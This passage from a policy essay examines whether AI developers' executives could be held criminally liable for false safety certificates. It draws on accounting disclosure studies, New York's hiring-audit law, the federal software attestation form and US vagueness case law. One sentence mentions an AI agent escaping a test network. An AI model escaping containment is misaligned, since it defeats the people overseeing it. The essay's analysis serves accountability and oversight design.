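A later study by the same two researchers and Biyu Wu suggests, more troublingly, that companies may have an incentive not to disclose weak controls. Global Compliance News' *Study disclosing internal control weaknesses may backfire* (2015) describes their sample of 659 companies that corrected their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. About 20% of them (134) had reported material weaknesses beforehand. (This figure isn't comparable with the 32.4%, which covers only companies known to have had weak controls.) The companies that had reported weaknesses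 were more likely to suffer penalties afterwards, according to the American Accounting Association. The researchers suggest that managers who had disclosed a weakness couldn't plausibly claim they hadn't known about it.

A finance chief who read the study could reasonably conclude that silence was safer, even if the companies that owned up also had the worst problems. Executives would draw the same conclusion from an AI law that punished them mainly on the basis of their own admissions.

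Pozner, Mohliver and Moore studied what companies did after correcting their accounts. They compared otherwise similar companies just above and just below the legislation's exemption threshold. Being covered affected whether a company replaced its chief executive, but not whether it replaced its finance chief. The finance chief has more to do with the accounts, but outsiders notice more when a chief executive leaves. Edelman might have predicted that companies would respond in ways outsiders would notice.

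### A software form that needed only a signature

In September 2022, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to use only software whose producers had attested that they developed it securely. Producers had until June 2024 to submit the attestation form for critical software, and until September for everything else, according to DEVOPSdigest's *Assessing the Response (or Lack Thereof) to the Secure Software Attestation Form*.

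CISA's software attestation form rested on better criteria than any claim about catastrophic risk. It listed practices from a published NIST framework, such as separating the networks used to build software and requiring multi-factor authentication. But the signer declared only that "to the best of my knowledge" the company "presently makes consistent use of" these practices, as quoted in ComplianceForge's *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2025). The declaration does not cover any past period or let the signer list exceptions. Early drafts required the chief executive or chief operating officer to sign, but the final version also let the chief executive choose another employee with authority to bind the company, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*. Industrial Cyber's *US launches secure software development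 attestation form to enhance federal cybersecurity* notes that a producer could choose to submit an outside assessment.

In a January 2025 order published in the Federal Register (2025), President Biden wrote that some companies committed to security practices but still left well-known, exploitable flaws in their software. He wanted producers to submit records supporting their attestations. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would check a sample, and another official would publish the results by company and product. Biden also encouraged that official to refer failures to the Attorney General. Under the order's timetable, the checks might not have started until July. President Trump rescinded large parts of the order in June, according to *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach*, so the plan was never properly tested.

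On 23 January 2026 OMB dropped the requirement. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Vought (2026) called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He left agencies free to keep using the form.

Not everyone in the industry was pleased. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner writes that his group, SAFECode, hadn't found the form especially burdensome, because any company with a mature security programme would already be doing what it described and one form covered the whole government. He expects companies to waste more time if each agency now sets its own requirements.

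Vought and Lipner disagree about how burdensome signing was, and neither offers data on whether software became safer. Lipner's defence also shows the form's main weakness. Signing was easy because a company had to state that it followed the practices but didn't have to submit a description of how. That saved careful companies pointless work, but it also let careless ones sign just as quickly, and nobody would check unless something went wrong.

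### 391 employers and 18 audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required an annual audit but not an executive's signature. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias, and they must publish the results and notify applicants.

The main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool passes 40% of the men who apply and 28% of the women, the ratio for women is 28 divided by 40, or 0.70. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.80 suggests a problem worth investigating. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70, keep using the tool, and still comply.

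*Null Compliance* (2024) examined how often employers posted the bias audits and notices required by New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools. In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, the students and researchers found only 18 audits and 13 notices.

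The other 373 may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool has enough influence over the decision. A tool qualifies if, for example, the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. The law therefore applies if a company weights the score at 34% and two interviews at 33% each, but a company using the same software can say that the law doesn't apply if it weights all three equally. Each employer makes this judgement for itself and doesn't have to tell anyone. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law didn't apply to them.

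The paper's title refers to this situation, in which outsiders can't tell non-compliance from exemption. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, but only 9% if 200 did. An AI law that let each developer decide whether its model was dangerous enough to need a certificate would leave the public with the same problem.

The audits that employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. Yet *Auditing Work*, a companion study by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), reports that auditors thought many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that line. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. These employers probably saw publication as the greater financial risk. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year,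 while a published ratio of 0.70 could become evidence in a much larger discrimination case. Managers with weak financial controls faced a similar choice.

The audits themselves may not be comparable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave it largely to the auditor to work out how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. (The White House accord on AI is just as open about methods.)

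The city's enforcement didn't make up for these gaps. It relied mainly on complaints, and applicants could hardly complain if they didn't know a tool had screened them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's inspectors had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same 32, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. A Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that inspectors had most trouble where employers disclosed nothing.

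The law did change some conduct. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law, and *Null Compliance* reports that one employer said it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Nobody measured whether the people who replaced the software were any fairer, so it is unclear whether the change helped applicants.

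### What a ritual leaves behind

Someone who favours certification can accept most of this and still want executives to sign. A company that treats certification as a formality still has to produce documents, and these can be useful later. One New York employer took down an audit showing ratios below 0.80 in two categories, but researchers know what it contained because other people had saved a copy. The managers who reported weak controls couldn't later claim ignorance, which was hard on them but is what a certificate is meant to achieve. An engineer with a concern is also better off knowing who will sign the certificate, because she can write to that person and keep a copy.

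This is a good reply to the claim that ritual achieves nothing, but it works only if the record contains facts that somebody might regret. A log showing that every employee attended the safety training won't help an investigator work out why an agent escaped from a test network. An executive can also easily avoid being the named person. On the software form, a chief executive could have an employee sign in her place. The reply also leaves out ritual's drawbacks. If the best testers on a small safety team spend a month a year on certificates, they lose a month of testing, and a judge who sees a thick file may be slower to ask what M actually did.

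### Wording that leaves less room

None of these researchers compared certificates with different wording, so any advice on drafting has to be inferred from the failures. The cases suggest that a company could sign some statements without changing anything, while others would be harder to sign without doing the work.

| Easy to sign without doing the work | Harder to sign without doing the work | Where the problem appeared |
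|---|---|---|
| "The law does not apply to this model," or silence | "We claim an exemption for M for the reasons in Annex A," filed with a regulator who can reject it | New York's hiring law |
| "We presently make consistent use of secure practices" | "Between 1 January and 31 December we ran the escape test before all nine training runs except run 6" | The software form |
| "We follow the listed practices" | "The records for each practice are in Annex B, and the regulator may choose which ones to check" | The software form |
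| "Our controls were effective" | "Our staff and testers reported these 14 weaknesses, and we have fixed 11" | Section 404 reports |
| "To the best of my knowledge" | "I put these questions to the people in Annex C, and their unedited answers are attached" | Sub-certification |

The sentences in the middle column include numbers, names or exceptions, so a single log or witness could disprove any one of them. The company also can't choose afterwards what it meant, which matters especially if it wrote the framework it is certifying against and can rewrite it.

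Better wording won't help much if executives who disclose weaknesses fare worse than those who stay silent. An executive who writes that three of 14 weaknesses remain gives her critics evidence to use against her. The law could treat a weakness more leniently if the company reported it before anyone else found it, and more harshly if the company knew about it and left it out. Otherwise her lawyers will advise her to find fewer weaknesses, and they will be able to cite the penalties from the accounting cases.

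## Can the criminal law punish a false certificate when the standard is vague?

A chief executive on trial for signing a false certificate could argue that the law itself is too vague to enforce. If the judge agreed, the jury would never consider what she signed. She could instead accept that the law is valid and argue that prosecutors hadn't proved her statement false. Lawmakers have to deal with these two arguments separately, though people who say that a vague standard "can't be enforced" often merge them.

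A law against knowingly lying to a tax inspector is clear enough for anyone to follow. If a shopkeeper tells the inspector that business is "fairly good", the law is no less clear, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that he lied.

### When a criminal law is too vague

Under the US Constitution, a criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives police, prosecutors and juries so little guidance that it invites arbitrary enforcement.

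In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California law for lack of guidance. The law required people whom police stopped on the street to produce "credible and reliable" identification. Officers stopped or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in under two years, though prosecutors charged him only twice. A state court had tried to clarify the phrase by requiring "reasonable assurance" that the identification was authentic. But the state's lawyers conceded that a suspect broke the law unless the officer was satisfied, so in practice each officer decided what counted as a crime. SB 1047 also relied on "reasonable assurance", but without the long practice that gives the phrase its meaning in accounting.

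Judges sometimes save a vague law by narrowing it. A jury convicted Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, partly on the theory that he had deprived the company of his "honest services". In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), he argued that nobody could tell what those words covered. The Supreme Court limited them to bribes and kickbacks to avoid what it called "a vagueness shoal", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deprivation of Honest Services*. Three justices did not join the whole opinion. Silvergate and Shah, both criminal defence lawyers, criticise the Court for narrowing the law instead of striking it down.

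The Supreme Court could narrow the honest services fraud law because earlier prosecutions had what it called a "solid core" of bribery and kickback cases (quoted in Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Honest Services Fraud Limited to Bribes and Kickbacks*). A judge who wanted to save a law about "unreasonable risk" from AI models would have to invent such a core, because there are no earlier AI cases to take it from.

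In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court found a clause about risk too vague. Federal law gave felons caught with guns at least 15 years in prison if they had three earlier convictions for violent felonies, which included any crime that "involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to ignore what the defendant had done, imagine an "ordinary case" of his crime, and decide whether that case was risky enough. The Court objected that the clause left unclear both how to estimate the risk and how much risk was too much. It might have tolerated one of these uncertainties, but not both. It had already ruled on the clause four times without finding a workable test, and it treated those failures as evidence of vagueness.

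In *Johnson*, the Court also said that a law can be too vague even if it clearly covers some conduct. It pointed out that in 1921 it had struck down a law against charging an "unjust or unreasonable rate", even though $1,000 for a pound of sugar would obviously have been unreasonable. Supporters of a loose AI law therefore couldn't defend the term "unreasonable risk" just by showing that it obviously covers some models, such as one that coaches anybody through making plague. But the Court added that it didn't generally doubt laws that apply a term such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did.

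### Why businesses get less protection

Courts apply the vagueness test more strictly to some kinds of law than to others. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an Illinois village's rule that shops needed a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. Flipside, a shop that displayed the *Marijuana Grower's Guide* near pipes and coloured rolling papers, argued that it couldn't tell what the rule covered. The Court upheld the rule and explained what makes the test stricter or looser.

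| Feature of the law | Effect on the test | A law that jails officers for false AI certificates |
|---|---|---|
| It regulates business | Looser, because companies can study the law in advance and ask officials what it means | Applies: the few frontier developers all have lawyers |
| It carries only civil penalties | Looser, because mistakes cost people less | Doesn't apply |
| It punishes only people who know what they are doing | Looser, mainly because they have had fair notice | Applies if the legislature requires knowledge |
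| It may discourage speech or another protected right | Stricter | Open to argument, because the law tells an officer what to say |

Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* criticises these as "blunt categorizations", and an AI certificate law would fall on both sides of them. The argument about speech is plausible. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the SEC couldn't make companies state that their products had not been found free of minerals that finance war in central Africa.

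The knowledge requirement makes a vague standard much easier to defend. The U.S. Supreme Court's later decision in *Chicago v. Morales* (1999) struck down a Chicago law against loitering by gang members. The Court contrasted that law, which required no guilty state of mind, with business rules that require one. In *Skilling*, the Court also wrote that the need to prove a guilty mind "further blunts any notice concern", as JURIST's *Supreme Court limits scope of ‘honest service’ doctrine in Enron, Conrad Black* (2010) reports.

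A knowledge requirement can't supply a missing standard. In *Screws v. United States* (1945), a case about police violence, several justices argued that acting wilfully doesn't make an undefined standard definite. An officer can know that her company skipped a test, but it is much less clear what it would mean for her to know that a risk is unreasonable if nobody has decided what makes it so.

An agency's guidance can help clarify a vague standard. The justices noted in *Hoffman Estates* that the village could still adopt regulations to narrow the uncertain parts of its rule, and that such regulations are often enough to clarify a rule governing business. An AI law would be less vulnerable to a vagueness challenge if an agency published guidance and answered developers' written questions before the officer had to sign the certificate.

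Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits convicting anyone of something that wasn't a crime when they did it, and the European Court of Human Rights has interpreted this to mean that people must be able to foresee what a criminal law covers. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager argued that French law didn't define medicines clearly enough for him to know that only pharmacists could sell some of his products. He lost, partly because French courts had already ruled on similar products and partly because the court expected professionals to take legal advice about the risks of their work. Article 7 would do little to protect an AI executive who knowingly lied about a test. The first executive prosecuted for certifying that a system posed no "unreasonable risk" would have a better argument, because her lawyers would have had no earlier rulings to consult.

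### Richard Scrushy's challenge to section 906

American executives have already challenged Sarbanes-Oxley as vague. Richard Scrushy, who ran the Alabama hospital company HealthSouth, became in 2003 the first chief executive charged with false certification under section 906, which carries up to 20 years in prison. His lawyer argued, according to the magazine CFO, that the section criminalized ordinary acts such as signing long reports written by other people. Other lawyers also raised the question, as in *Is Sarbanes-Oxley Vulnerable to Constitutional Challenge?* (Salky and Rosman, 2004).

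Scrushy argued that "fairly presents, in all material respects" was too unclear to tell executives their duty, and that "willfully certifies" didn't describe a crime, because certifying something is an innocent act. Judge Karon Bowdre of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama rejected both arguments on 23 November 2004 in *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*.

She conceded that materiality and fair presentation lack "quantitative certainty". But Congress had borrowed the words from fields that had used them for decades. Courts already tested materiality by asking whether a reasonable shareholder would probably consider a fact important in deciding how to vote. Auditors had long applied "fairly presents" to accounts, and Congress had used similar wording in laws on pensions and investment companies. As for "willfully", a tax law in force since 1954 punishes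 people who willfully sign a return they don't believe is true, though signing a tax return is also innocent in itself.

Bowdre also relied on the state of mind that prosecutors had to prove. On her reading, they had to show that Scrushy knew the report was materially false, knew that the law forbade certifying it, and intended to break the law. A defendant who knew and intended all this can hardly claim that he had no warning. She left to the jury the separate question of whether HealthSouth's reports were in fact unfair.

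Although prosecutors won the argument about vagueness, they failed to convict Scrushy. Alabama Public Radio's *Judge Drops More Charges Against Scrushy* (2005) reported that Bowdre threw out the second of the three Sarbanes-Oxley counts in May 2005. The next month, the jury acquitted Scrushy of all the remaining charges. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, and nobody seriously doubted that the accounts were false, but the jurors weren't convinced that Scrushy knew.

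Congress couldn't borrow much from existing law to set the standard for an AI certificate. American laws, including the one on toxic chemicals, already use the term "unreasonable risk". But under the toxic chemicals law, the Environmental Protection Agency decides which chemicals pose such a risk, and companies mostly face penalties for breaking the rules it then writes. They don't have to decide for themselves, under threat of prison, which risks are unreasonable.

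### When a statement counts as false

Suppose the law is valid. Prosecutors must still prove that the executive's sentence was false, and courts read such sentences quite literally.

At a bankruptcy hearing in the 1960s, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one for about six months. He didn't mention that he had also had a personal account for nearly five years. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction because his answer was literally true and the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question. No one asks an executive follow-up questions when they sign a certificate, so whoever drafts it has to include those questions in the form.

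Ambiguous words can also defeat a prosecution. In 1955 a federal judge dismissed charges that Owen Lattimore, a scholar of Asia, had lied to senators by denying that he was a "follower of the Communist line", because the phrase could mean too many things. If words have a fairly plain meaning in context, courts usually let the jury decide what the speaker understood by them. But in *United States v. Whiteside* (2002), a federal appeals court overturned the convictions of two hospital executives who had claimed government reimbursement under unclear rules, because prosecutors had to show that the claims were untrue under any reasonable reading of the rules and hadn't done so.

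A statement can also mislead without being false. Patrick Daley Thompson, a Chicago politician, borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. After the bank failed, he told the people collecting the debt that he had borrowed $110,000, which was the size of the first loan. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the law he was accused of breaking covers false statements but not those that are misleading but true. It sent the case back to a lower court to consider whether his statement was false in context. Legislators can avoid this problem by also banning misleading statements, as California did in SB 53.

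Opinions are even harder to prove false. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later sued Omnicare over some of them, and investors sued too. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion is false if the speaker doesn't hold it, or if it includes a supporting fact that is untrue. It can also mislead by leaving out something important about its basis, such as the fact that the company never asked a lawyer.

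*Omnicare* was a civil case under a securities law that covers misleading omissions. A criminal court applying a law that covers only false statements might treat an insincere opinion as a lie but refuse to convict someone for failing to disclose how little work went into an opinion.

### Guilty although the experts approved

An executive could also defend herself by calling experts to testify that she did what everyone in the field does. Three accountants tried this defense in the Second Circuit case *United States of America v. Carl J. Simon* (1969). The SEC cited that decision when it read "fairly presents" as requiring more than following accounting rules.

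Carl Simon and two colleagues audited Continental Vending Machine Corporation. Continental had been lending money to an affiliate called Valley, which lent it to Continental's president, Harold Roth, to use in the stock market. When the auditors signed in February 1963, Valley owed Continental about $3.9 million and couldn't repay it because Roth couldn't repay Valley. Roth and members of his family put up securities as collateral, which the auditors valued at $2.98 million.

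According to a footnote in the accounts, the debt was secured. The footnote deducted about $1 million that Continental owed Valley, which left about $2.9 million, just less than the value of the collateral. But Valley had pledged Continental's promissory notes to two banks, so Continental couldn't set off that $1 million, and the collateral was worth about $900,000 less than the debt. About 80% of the collateral was Continental's own shares and bonds, which would lose their value just when Continental needed them. Five days after the accounts went out, the collateral was worth $395,000. The footnote didn't disclose what the collateral was or that Roth had the money.

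Eight leading accountants testified for the defence that, apart from the deduction, the footnote was consistent with accepted principles. Seven of them thought it would have been inappropriate to mention Roth's borrowing. The trial judge refused to treat this testimony as close to a complete defence. He told the jury that the "critical test" was whether the accounts as a whole fairly presented Continental's position and, if they didn't, whether the auditors had acted in good faith. Following accepted standards was persuasive but not conclusive evidence of good faith. The jury convicted all three, and the judge fined them but sent none of them to prison.

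The appeals court agreed with him, at least where the experts could point to no specific rule and had relied on the auditors' honest judgement. The court said the public's trust in a certificate would be "a snare and a delusion" unless the certificate at least implied that, as far as the auditors knew, insiders hadn't looted the company.

*Simon* is strong evidence that following settled standards isn't a full defence. It also suggests that prosecutors don't need a settled rule on the exact point in dispute, since no rule covered disclosing what an affiliate did with its loans. It is weaker evidence that prosecutors could do without standards altogether, because the jury still judged the accounts by fair presentation, a test the defence experts also accepted, and anybody would recognise the hidden fact as dishonest.

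Professional standards can help prosecutors as well. Quimbee's *United States v. Weiner* describes a later case in which witnesses testified that auditors hadn't followed the standards for confirming accounts. The judge let the jury consider such departures when deciding whether the auditors had acted knowingly, and the jury convicted them.

If an AI executive hid a test in which M had written a working cyberattack, respected evaluators might testify that companies don't usually publish early test runs, but under the reasoning in *Simon*, a jury could still convict her. A written rule that early runs needn't appear in the certificate would protect her much better than custom would, so honest executives have their own reason to want precise standards.

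### "We ran the listed evaluations and disclosed all results"

If Congress made it a crime for an officer to sign an AI certificate that she knows is false in a material respect, a defendant's vagueness challenge would probably fail. The law would use ordinary words, regulate a handful of companies, and punish only officers who knew their certificates were false.

What the company left out determines whether prosecutors could prove the sentence false. Suppose the list includes a biology test that staff ran three times with different prompts. M scored 22%, 25% and 61%, and the company disclosed only the first two scores. The executive might argue that the third run was an experiment with prompts and not part of the listed evaluation. But if she had emailed a colleague about "the third biology run", a jury could easily decide that she considered it a result, and convict her.

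Suppose staff also ran a different biology test, got an alarming result, and left it off the list. The sentence would be literally true, because it covers only "the listed evaluations". The prosecution would probably fail under *Bronston* and *Thompson*, even though the reader has learned less than in the first case.

Better wording would fix most of this: "Annex A gives the score of every attempt to measure M's ability in biology between 1 March and 1 October, including unfinished attempts and attempts with changed prompts." Congress should also punish an officer who knowingly leaves out a fact whose omission makes the certificate misleading, so that a company can't exploit a gap in the definition of "attempt".

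### "We complied with our framework"

The law would probably survive a vagueness challenge here too, since the executive could hardly complain that she had no notice of a framework her own company wrote. A law that made it a crime to break the framework, rather than only to lie about complying with it, would be easier to attack because every vague clause would become part of the definition of the crime.

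The loose clauses would still make it hard to prove the statement false. If staff missed a fixed deadline for the biology tests, a message telling the executive about the delay would be strong evidence against her. But if the framework calls only for "appropriate" testing, a prosecutor would have to prove that no reasonable reading of "appropriate" allowed the delay. The prosecutor would probably lose in a court that followed *Whiteside*.

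Congress would want to add "in all material respects" to the certificate so that minor lapses don't make it false, but the law would then have to specify to whom a breach must matter. In the *Scrushy* ruling, Bowdre could refer to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. That test doesn't fit AI safety, because a catastrophe would kill people who own no shares. The law could instead define a breach as material if it would matter to a reasonable regulator deciding whether the model should stay on the market.

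The executive could also answer each clause separately with "yes", "no" or "does not apply" and a reason. Prosecutors would then have to choose one answer and prove it false, and the jurors would all be considering the same breach. Prosecutors still couldn't use a clause that has neither a date nor a test that somebody could fail, so the agency would need to reject frameworks that contain many such clauses.

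### "The model poses no unreasonable risk"

This sentence could fail on both grounds. Prosecutors would say that M is a real model with real test results, unlike the imaginary crimes in *Johnson*, and that juries already decide whether drivers took unreasonable risks. The defence would answer that jurors know about driving but have never released an AI model. The danger from M also depends on what strangers may do with it later, so a court would have to imagine what would happen after its release, much as judges once had to imagine whether a burglar would meet a homeowner. Both uncertainties from *Johnson* would be present, because experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and nobody has set the level at which the risk becomes unreasonable.

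Arbitrary enforcement would also be a danger. Two companies might certify equally risky models on the same day. If criminals later used one of the models to shut down a city's hospitals, prosecutors could charge that company's executive and ignore the other, even though the two certificates were equally accurate when the executives signed them.

I would not expect a vagueness challenge to succeed easily if Congress required knowledge and told an agency to define the risk. If Congress did neither, the challenge would be serious.

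Proving the sentence false would be harder still, because it is largely an opinion. If the executive sincerely thought M was safe enough, she didn't lie, even if M caused a disaster the next month. Prosecutors would have a good case only if they could show that she didn't believe what she signed, for example with a message telling her finance chief that M was "nowhere near safe" but that the company had to release it anyway. They then wouldn't need to settle how dangerous M was, because the lie would be about her own belief.

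A redraft would separate the opinion from the facts supporting it: "In my opinion, M is below the risk limit in the agency's regulation. I based this on the results in Annex B, and I know of no other result or written objection that contradicts this opinion." A hidden test result or an unanswered objection could disprove the second sentence even if nobody could disprove the first.

The regulation would need just as much care. Suppose it set the limit for biology at AI doubling a beginner's chance of success. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the central estimate of AI's effect was below that limit, but the top of its uncertainty interval was above it. Unless the regulation specified which figure counts, two honest executives could sign opposite certificates based on the same trial, and under *Whiteside* a prosecutor might be unable to convict either.
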